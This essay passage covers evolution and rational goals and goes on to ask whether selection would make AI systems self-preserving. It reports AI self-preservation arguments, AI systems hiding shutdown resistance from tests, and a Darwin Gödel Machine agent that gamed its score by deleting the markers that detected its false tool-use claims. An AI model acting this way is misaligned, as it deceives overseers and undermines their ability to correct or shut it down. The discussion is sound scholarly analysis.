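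For example, suppose the resource is worth 10 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 2. A rival claims the resource half the time, and an individual would win 40% of the resulting fights. If the individual claims the resource, it gets 10 when the rival doesn't and an average of 2 when the rival does, or 6 overall. An individual that claims the resource only when it thinks it is stronger misses this gain unless it overrates its strength. But an individual with accurate beliefs would also claim the resource if it weighed the payoffs. Overconfidence helps here by offsetting a poor decision rule, much as it helped investors who were otherwise too cautious for their wealth to grow quickly.

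Overconfidence has a clearer advantage if rivals can see it and back down, as they did from the spiteful person at the lake in the previous section. Someone with accurate beliefs could gain as much only with a convincing bluff. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves to deceive others more effectively. His argument, like Robert Frank's account of emotions, depends on how easily others can detect a fake.

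Selection may also leave beliefs free to vary. In Salahshour (2025), *Perceptual rationality*, agents choose rationally, but their perceptions of costs and benefits evolve. Each agent decides whether to pay 1 unit into a common fund. Suppose there are five agents and the fund triples each contribution and shares it equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 of its own unit. An agent with accurate perceptions keeps the money, while one that underestimates the cost as 0.5 contributes. An agent that also overestimates the benefit as 0.9 contributes too. In the simplest version of the game, selection favours neither of the last two agents over the other, because they act alike. Salahshour found that perceptions became very diverse, although every agent was rational given what it perceived.

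### Does fitness beat truth?

The psychologist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue for the stronger conclusion that selection almost always favours perceptions that track fitness over perceptions that track the truth. Their "fitness beats truth" theorem, published in 2021, compares two strategies for choosing between options using sensory signals. The "truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world behind each signal, then chooses the option whose most probable state has the higher fitness. The "fitness-only" strategy chooses the option whose signal has the higher expected fitness.

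Suppose a blue glint means a 60% chance of a pond worth 10 and a 40% chance of nothing. A green patch means a 60% chance of a stream worth 7 and a 40% chance of a spring worth 9. An animal using the truth strategy compares the most likely outcomes, the pond and the stream, and chooses blue. An animal using the fitness-only strategy compares the average values, 6 for blue and 7.8 for green, and chooses green.

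The theorem considers every possible way in which fitness could depend on the state of the world. If an animal can have *n* different perceptions, the probability that the fitness-only strategy beats the truth strategy is at least

(*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1).

This is 80% for 11 perceptions and 98% for 101. Hoffman compares perception to the icons on a computer screen, which are useful because they hide what goes on inside the machine.

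The main weakness of the argument is that the truth strategy ignores the less likely possibility, treating a 60% chance of a pond as certain. An agent that kept both probabilities and maximised expected fitness would choose green, and could never do worse than the fitness-only strategy. The theorem therefore counts against acting on a best guess, but not against having accurate beliefs. It also gives equal weight to all fitness functions, including those in which a slightly larger pond is excellent and one slightly larger still is deadly, while effects in nature often change more gradually.

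The theorem also considers only one goal at a time. A thirsty animal might need to see only whether water is good to drink, but may later need to know whether it can wade across. In a 2022 article, Marlene Berke and colleagues argued that perception must become more accurate if it has to serve many goals without changing to suit each one. In their evolutionary simulations, the difference between useful and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent goals increased.

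### The cost of learning

Even useful knowledge may not be worth acquiring. Frédéric Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki tested this by breeding fruit flies for their ability to learn. In each generation, flies met two fruit-flavoured foods, one of which contained bitter quinine. Some hours later they could lay eggs on the same two flavours, now without quinine. The experimenters bred from the eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter, so flies that remembered the difference had more descendants. From about the fifteenth generation, the selected populations learned markedly better than before and could also apply their learning to new flavours.

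In 2003 Mery and Kawecki reported that larvae from these populations competed less well than larvae from unselected ones when food was scarce. The larvae had this disadvantage whether or not they used their ability to learn. In an experiment published in 2004, flies from the selected populations laid fewer eggs when they had to use their learning. These disadvantages may explain why the original flies learned poorly although they carried the genetic variation needed to learn better.

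Learning may have drawbacks in the wild too. Lisa Evans, Karen Smith and Nigel Raine (2017) tested how quickly 85 bumblebee workers learned in a laboratory and then followed their foraging outdoors for the rest of their lives. Fast and slow learners collected food at similar rates, but fast learners foraged for fewer days, so slow learners brought more food to the colony over their lifetimes. This is a correlation, so something other than learning may have shortened the fast learners' working lives. Workers also seldom reproduce, so selection depends on how well the whole colony does. Raine and Lars Chittka had found in 2008 that colonies whose workers learned faster collected more nectar.

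The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have argued on evolutionary grounds that people rely on simple rules of thumb instead of deciding as rational choice theory describes. Schulz (2011), in *Gigerenzer's evolutionary arguments against rational choice theory*, replies that we know too little about our evolutionary past to tell whether their premises are true. We would need to know which problems our ancestors faced, how much better they would have done by calculating, and how much food and time the calculation would have required.

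## Would agents shaped by selection aim at their own survival?

Selection tends to produce agents that want many separate things, such as food, sex and relief from pain, rather than agents that aim only to stay alive. An agent that aimed only at survival would be a rational optimiser, but this doesn't make it a likely product of selection. Writers on AI disagree over whether competition between AI systems would favour self-preservation, and there is little experimental evidence either way.

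### From survival to expected utility

In *Self-preservation as a foundation of rational behavior under risk*, Karni and Schmeidler (1986) derived expected utility theory, the economists' standard of rational choice, from the goal of maximising life expectancy and a principle of self-preservation, as Sinn (2003) reports in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*.

A simple version of the argument needs only elementary probability. Let *s*(*x*) be an agent's chance of surviving if it ends up with outcome *x*. If a gamble leads to outcome *x*ᵢ with probability *p*ᵢ, the agent's overall chance of surviving is

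*p*₁*s*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*s*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*s*(*x*ₙ).

This total is an expected utility, where each outcome's utility is the chance of surviving given that outcome. An agent that always picks the gamble with the highest total therefore maximises expected utility.

The derivation requires the agent to know the probabilities, or at least act as if it did. It also requires a definite period over which to maximise survival, because the best choice can depend on the period. Suppose an operation kills one patient in ten and gives the others 20 more years, while patients who refuse it live exactly five more. A patient who wants the best chance of being alive next year should refuse, but one who wants the longest expected life should accept, since the operation gives an average of 18 years. Both patients maximise expected utility, but they have different utility functions.

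The last condition is that the chance of surviving with a given outcome stays the same across the choices being compared. This can fail when survival depends on beating a rival. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, studied contests in which the winner has all the offspring and the losers have none. With two contestants, their examples include these three options, each of which yields 1 on average:

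| Option | Result | Option it usually beats |
|---|---|---|
| A | Always 1 | C, two times in three |
| B | 1.5 two times in three, otherwise 0 | A, two times in three |
| C | 2.5 one time in three, otherwise 0.25 | B, five times in nine |

B is the better choice against A, A against C, and C against B. No utility that depends only on an animal's own result can rank the options this way. But if the mix of rivals is fixed, each result again has a definite chance of winning, and the formula applies.

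The derivation also works for any other event an agent might want to make as likely as possible, such as having a grandchild or reaching the South Pole. It therefore shows that a survival-maximiser is one kind of rational optimiser, but not that rational optimisers want to survive or that selection favours agents that do.

### A hungry bird

Suppose a small bird needs 10 units of food by nightfall to survive until morning. It can feed at a place that always yields 8 units, or at one that yields 0 or 16 with equal probability. Both average 8. The bird will die if it takes the sure 8 and has a 50% chance of living if it gambles, so it should gamble. On a milder night, when it needs only 6 units, the sure 8 keeps it alive and the gamble still gives it only a 50% chance.

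Biologists call this the energy-budget rule: an animal should avoid risk when it expects to get enough food and seek risk when it doesn't. The bird has the same aim on both nights. It takes risks on the first night and avoids them on the second because the amount of food it needs to survive has fallen from 10 units to 6.

In 1980 Thomas Caraco and colleagues reported that yellow-eyed juncos, which are small songbirds, followed the rule. They preferred a constant supply of seeds when they could expect to meet their energy needs, and a variable supply with the same average when they couldn't. But later results were mixed. In 1996 Alex Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson reviewed 59 studies of foraging under risk. When the amount of food varied, animals usually avoided risk and were sometimes indifferent to it, and their preference depended on their energy budget in only some of the studies. When the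 delay before the food varied, animals preferred the variable delay.

The energy-budget rule doesn't explain this difference between amounts and delays. Kacelnik and Bateson thought a better general explanation was that animals judge quantities in proportion to their size, so the difference between 2 and 4 seeds seems larger than the difference between 12 and 14. An animal that perceives amounts this way undervalues the large prize in a gamble, whether or not it is close to starving. The juncos' choices are therefore good evidence that some animals adjust their risks to their needs, but not that animals in general maximise their chance of surviving.

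### Whose survival comes first?

Sinn considers the common claim that selection produces a preference for the highest probability of survival. A population that risks extinction in every generation, like the insects that always laid their eggs on high ground, will eventually die out, however fast it grows in the meantime. Sinn concludes that avoiding extinction takes priority over growth.

Sinn supports this with a biologist's remark that none of a living person's trillions of ancestors died before reaching reproductive age. But those ancestors also all reproduced, and each could have died soon afterwards without ending the line of descent. Sinn's argument is about the survival of a whole population whose members share the same risk, so it gives an individual no reason to put its own life first.

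His conclusion also depends on the risk staying constant. If individuals face separate risks, a population becomes less likely to go extinct as it grows. The economist Moshe Levy suggests paying more attention to the probability of having descendants for ever, a criterion that covers this case.

For example, suppose every animal in a line independently has two offspring with probability 0.6 and none otherwise. The chance *q* that one animal's line eventually dies out satisfies

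*q* = 0.4 + 0.6*q*²,

because the line ends either if the animal has no offspring or if the lines of both offspring end. The relevant solution is two thirds. An animal that has already produced *n* offspring therefore has descendants for ever with probability 1 − (2/3)ⁿ. This is 56% for two offspring and 80% for four. Two offspring for certain are better than an even chance of none or four, which gives only 40%.

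This is the same calculation as for the bird, but for the survival of the line instead of the individual. Levy shows that this criterion leads to risk aversion, so an observer could mistake an animal that follows it for one that is cautious about its own life.

### Survival as a means or an end

An agent that reliably keeps itself alive may not care about survival for its own sake. Suppose one lighthouse keeper wants to live as long as possible, and another wants the lamp to stay lit, which he can ensure only while he is alive. Both eat well, see a doctor when ill and keep away from the cliff edge. A third keeper might do the same out of habit, without any long-term aim.

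The first two keepers would act differently if the lamp went out in a storm and climbing the tower to relight it were dangerous. The keeper who wants to live would stay in bed, while the one who cares about the lamp would climb. They would also differ if a more reliable keeper offered to take over permanently, on condition that the current keeper gave up his only source of food. The keeper who cares about the lamp would accept if he were sure the newcomer would keep it lit.

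Selection changes the proportions of these keepers only if their behaviour differs in a way that affects who remains. If there are no storms, employers who keep everyone still alive will retain both types equally. Now suppose each storm puts out the lamps and kills one in ten of the keepers who climb. If nothing happens to the keepers who stay in bed, they will eventually outnumber the climbers. But if employers dismiss half of those who leave the lamp dark after each storm, only about 0.1% of the stay-in-bed type will still have jobs after ten storms, compared with 35% of the climbers. Which motive spreads therefore depends on what the employers reward and on how often the motives lead to different acts.

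The same reasoning applies to machines. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would have reason to protect themselves, since a system that no longer exists can't pursue its goal. Such a system could protect itself without valuing its existence. Unlike a system that valued its own survival, it should stop protecting itself if it became convinced that a replacement would achieve the goal better.

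*Optimisation*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, distinguishes between behaviour that an agent chooses by predicting its result and behaviour that exists because past selection favoured it. A hacker looking for a way into a secure system uses foresight, whereas bacteria develop resistance to an antibiotic without it. Selected behaviour, like the billiard player's trained habits, may fail in unfamiliar conditions. The third lighthouse keeper, for example, might keep away from cliffs but walk into traffic after being moved to a city.

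One reader of the essay suggested that selection may favour agents that predict, and so can work out what to do for themselves, if conditions vary so much from place to place that no fixed habit works well. Even then, the agent needs something to aim at, and selection usually gives it goals other than survival or fitness.

### Why evolved creatures have many wants

People like sugar, enjoy sex while using contraception and care about their standing among people they will never have children with. If selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, it is puzzling that people don't simply want descendants and treat everything else as a means to that end. Someone who wanted only descendants would still eat, because starving would prevent them from having children.

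Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, explain this by the limits of what an animal can know. In their model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as an opportunity to eat. Each choice leads to success, such as living long enough to reproduce, with some probability. The agent gets a utility of 1 from success and may also get a utility of *y* from eating itself. It eats if

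*y* + δ > 0,

where δ is its estimate of how much eating changes the chance of success. If the agent makes perfect use of its information, the best value of *y* is zero, so it should care only about success. If it makes mistakes, some pleasure or displeasure in the act itself almost always helps.

A person who has never seen a famine, for example, may think that eating a spare meal does nothing for his chances, although stored fat could save his life in one. He can't learn this from experience, because one lifetime contains too few famines. Enjoying food makes him eat anyway. Learning about reproduction is just as hard. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time. Someone who found only births rewarding would need about fifty encounters, on average, for each reward, and many more to learn which partners or circumstances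 improved the odds.

Mutations could in principle give people better beliefs instead. But Samuelson and Swinkels point out that a mutation can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, and selection then favours the degree of liking that works best. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects on the body would take far more trial and error. They also suggest that selection should make people especially afraid of dangers they can't safely learn about from experience. Such fears would protect people's lives even if they had no general wish to survive.

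The model also explains some choices that look inconsistent. Suppose a man thinks that eating a steak in front of him would lower his chance of success by 4 percentage points, when it would actually raise it by 2. He also thinks that a dangerous hunting trip would lower his chance by 4 points, when it would actually lower it by 3. He should eat the steak and stay at home. If only the pleasure of eating motivated him, he would do both when it was worth more than 0.04 to him and neither when it was worth less. But if the pleasure is worth 0.02, and leaving a visible steak uneaten bothers him by a further 0.03, he eats the steak and skips the hunt. His desire for food then depends on whether it is within reach, which helps him because he judges the effects of eating less reliably than those of hunting. He may also regret entering a restaurant where he couldn't resist the steak.

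Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, offer a related explanation. Over many generations, selection can build in the information that food is good for an animal, but only the animal can see where the food is today. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a utility made up of offspring plus an extra term for the animal's own actions leads it to the best choice given both kinds of information. Such an animal would choose more food even if it expected somewhat fewer offspring as a result. In the conditions in which its tastes evolved, it would not actually have fewer offspring, because its expectations leave out part of what food does for it. When conditions change, the extra wants can work against reproduction. Rayo and Robson give the example of birth rates falling as countries grew richer.

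Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, instead emphasises the history of the brain in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). He argues that animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. Selection had attached those rewards to things correlated with reproduction, such as fatty food and sex. When human ancestors became better at planning, they used this ability to get the existing rewards. That required much smaller changes to the brain than replacing all the rewards with the single goal of fitness, a concept nobody had until the last two centuries.

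These explanations differ on what further selection would do. Yudkowsky thinks another billion years of it might produce creatures that care only about spreading their genes. Samuelson and Swinkels' account implies that selection would keep favouring separate wants as long as creatures made mistakes about what helped them reproduce.

Both explanations apply to survival as well as to reproduction. Sinn observes that people drink because they are thirsty, not because they have worked out that their blood is too thick, and avoid pain because it hurts, not to protect their joints. People who understand death can also want to stay alive for its own sake, but they want other things too, and often risk their lives for their children, for status or for excitement.

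### Would competition make AI systems selfish?

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition could give AI systems the drives of evolved animals. AI systems differ, new versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread more widely than others, so the conditions for selection hold. Competing companies and armed forces have reason to hand more and more decisions to whichever systems work best. Hendrycks expects the most successful systems to deceive people and gain power, and he expects systems that look after their own interests to outlast those that put humans first.

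The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that this kind of selection is closer to domestication. Wild animals reproduce if they escape predators and find mates, but a farmer decides which sheep will breed. A ram that attacks the farmer may leave no lambs, even if it is good at defending itself. Similarly, developers decide which AI systems to copy and improve, and can choose obedient and unaggressive ones. A fiercely competitive market would then favour systems that customers want, and these need not be selfish. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could become dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

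The disagreement is therefore partly about how much control developers will keep. Hendrycks thinks competition will weaken it, because a company that supervises its systems closely may lose business to one that doesn't. Boudry and Friederich's comparison with sheep also assumes that breeders can see the traits they want to remove. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate systems openly resist being switched off, and ten more resist only when nobody is testing them. A test that catches 95% of the open resisters and none of the hidden ones leaves five open and ten hidden. Selection by the developers has cut the total from 110 to 15, which supports Boudry and Friederich, but the share of resisters that tests miss has risen from about a tenth to two thirds.

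It is also unclear how far training an AI system counts as selection. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers inside a network so that its output scores better. *Optimisation* lists this as a selective process, but some readers objected that it has no population of competing candidates, only one network that keeps changing. Others replied that each step selects one small change over other possible changes. On either view, training favours whatever scores well. A network that scores badly is changed rather than eliminated, so self-protection develops during training only if it raises the score or comes along with something else that does.

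### Which goals could survive competition?

Some authors make the broader claim that competition would limit which goals intelligent machines can have. They argue against the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The usual example is a highly intelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible.

*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, another LessWrong essay, claims that such a machine would lose to one that didn't make paper clips, and that in time only machines whose goal was to go on existing would remain. Suppose two machines can each double their resources every year by reinvesting everything, but one first spends 1% of its resources on paper clips each year. After 500 years, that machine would have less than 1% as much as the other.

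This works only against an impatient machine. A machine that wanted as many paper clips as possible in the end would make none while it had rivals, since each unit it reinvested now would make many more clips later. It would grow just as fast as the machine that only wanted to exist. As with investors, growth depends on the machine's patience as well as its final goal. The machine that only wanted to exist might even grow more slowly, if it turned down profitable risks to protect itself.

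*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), also on LessWrong, makes a more careful argument that draws on the philosopher Nick Land. It accepts that strange minds are possible, that intelligence does not lead to human morality, and that a machine can pursue science and computing power only as means to making paper clips. But it claims that in a rich, competitive environment, machines that value intelligence and keeping their options open for their own sake have an advantage. Drives that start as means would become ends. The essay therefore predicts machines that aim to become more intelligent, which is a different aim from survival.

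The proposed reason is that keeping a narrow goal takes extra work. A machine whose goal is to make paper clips has to keep working out what counts as a paper clip as its understanding of physics changes. It also has to resist changes to itself that would make it more competitive but weaken that goal. A rival without such a goal avoids this work.

The essay doesn't estimate how much work this would take, and it could be tiny compared with everything else an advanced machine does. The rival may have to do the same work, because "intelligence" is also an abstract idea that a machine would have to reinterpret as its understanding changed. The essay offers human beings as weak evidence, since drives that once led people to explore the next valley now lead them to build particle accelerators. But people still like sugar, as the essay admits, so intelligence has extended some evolved wants without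 replacing the others.

A reader of the essay raised ants as a counterexample. Ants are very successful without much intelligence because they are well suited to their surroundings. Simple AI agents that copied themselves quickly, using few resources, might likewise outcompete a few very clever ones. The reply was that ants do not compete with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. This answers the objection only if the clever agents can find and remove the simple ones. Humans have not managed to eliminate many of the insects and bacteria they want to be rid of.

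The most serious difficulty the essay names for its view is "lock-in", where a machine with a narrow goal might defeat all its rivals early and then prevent new ones from arising. The essay replies that such a machine would still need great intelligence to keep control. That is plausible, but the machine could use its intelligence to serve its narrow goal, and without rivals, selection would not change that goal. The essay also lists findings that would count against its view, such as machines keeping their original training goals as their understanding changes, or agents with narrow goals regularly beating agents that seek intelligence.

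### Experiments that select AI agents

Testing these arguments would require AI agents that inherit different traits and leave more successors when they perform better. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran an experiment of this kind in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Agents based on language models could give one another points, and each gift was worth more to the receiver than to the giver. The agents with the most points stayed for the next generation, and new agents, which were shown the survivors' strategies, replaced the rest. Groups based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over time, while groups based on GPT-4o did not. Replacing the poorest performers therefore didn't always make agents selfish. But only the written strategies changed between generations, not the underlying models.

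In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues let coding agents rewrite their own programs, and versions that did better on programming tests were more likely to produce new versions. The best agents' success rate on one set of real programming problems rose from 20% to 50%. When the researchers used the system to reduce false claims about having run tools, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that detected such claims. We would expect this if selection favours high scores however agents get them. The experiment gave agents little reason to protect themselves, since working versions stayed in the archive of agents even if they scored poorly.

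Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami (2025) observed self-protection in a simulated world where agents based on language models died if they ran out of energy. Many abandoned their task when it required them to cross a deadly zone. But this caution came from the models' earlier training, which included a great deal of writing by people who wanted to live. It would be evidence about selection only if cautious agents had left more successors than bold ones and passed on their caution, making later generations more cautious. To find out whether those later agents valued survival itself, an experimenter would have to offer them a choice that the selection process had never included, such as whether to let a better agent finish the task in their place.
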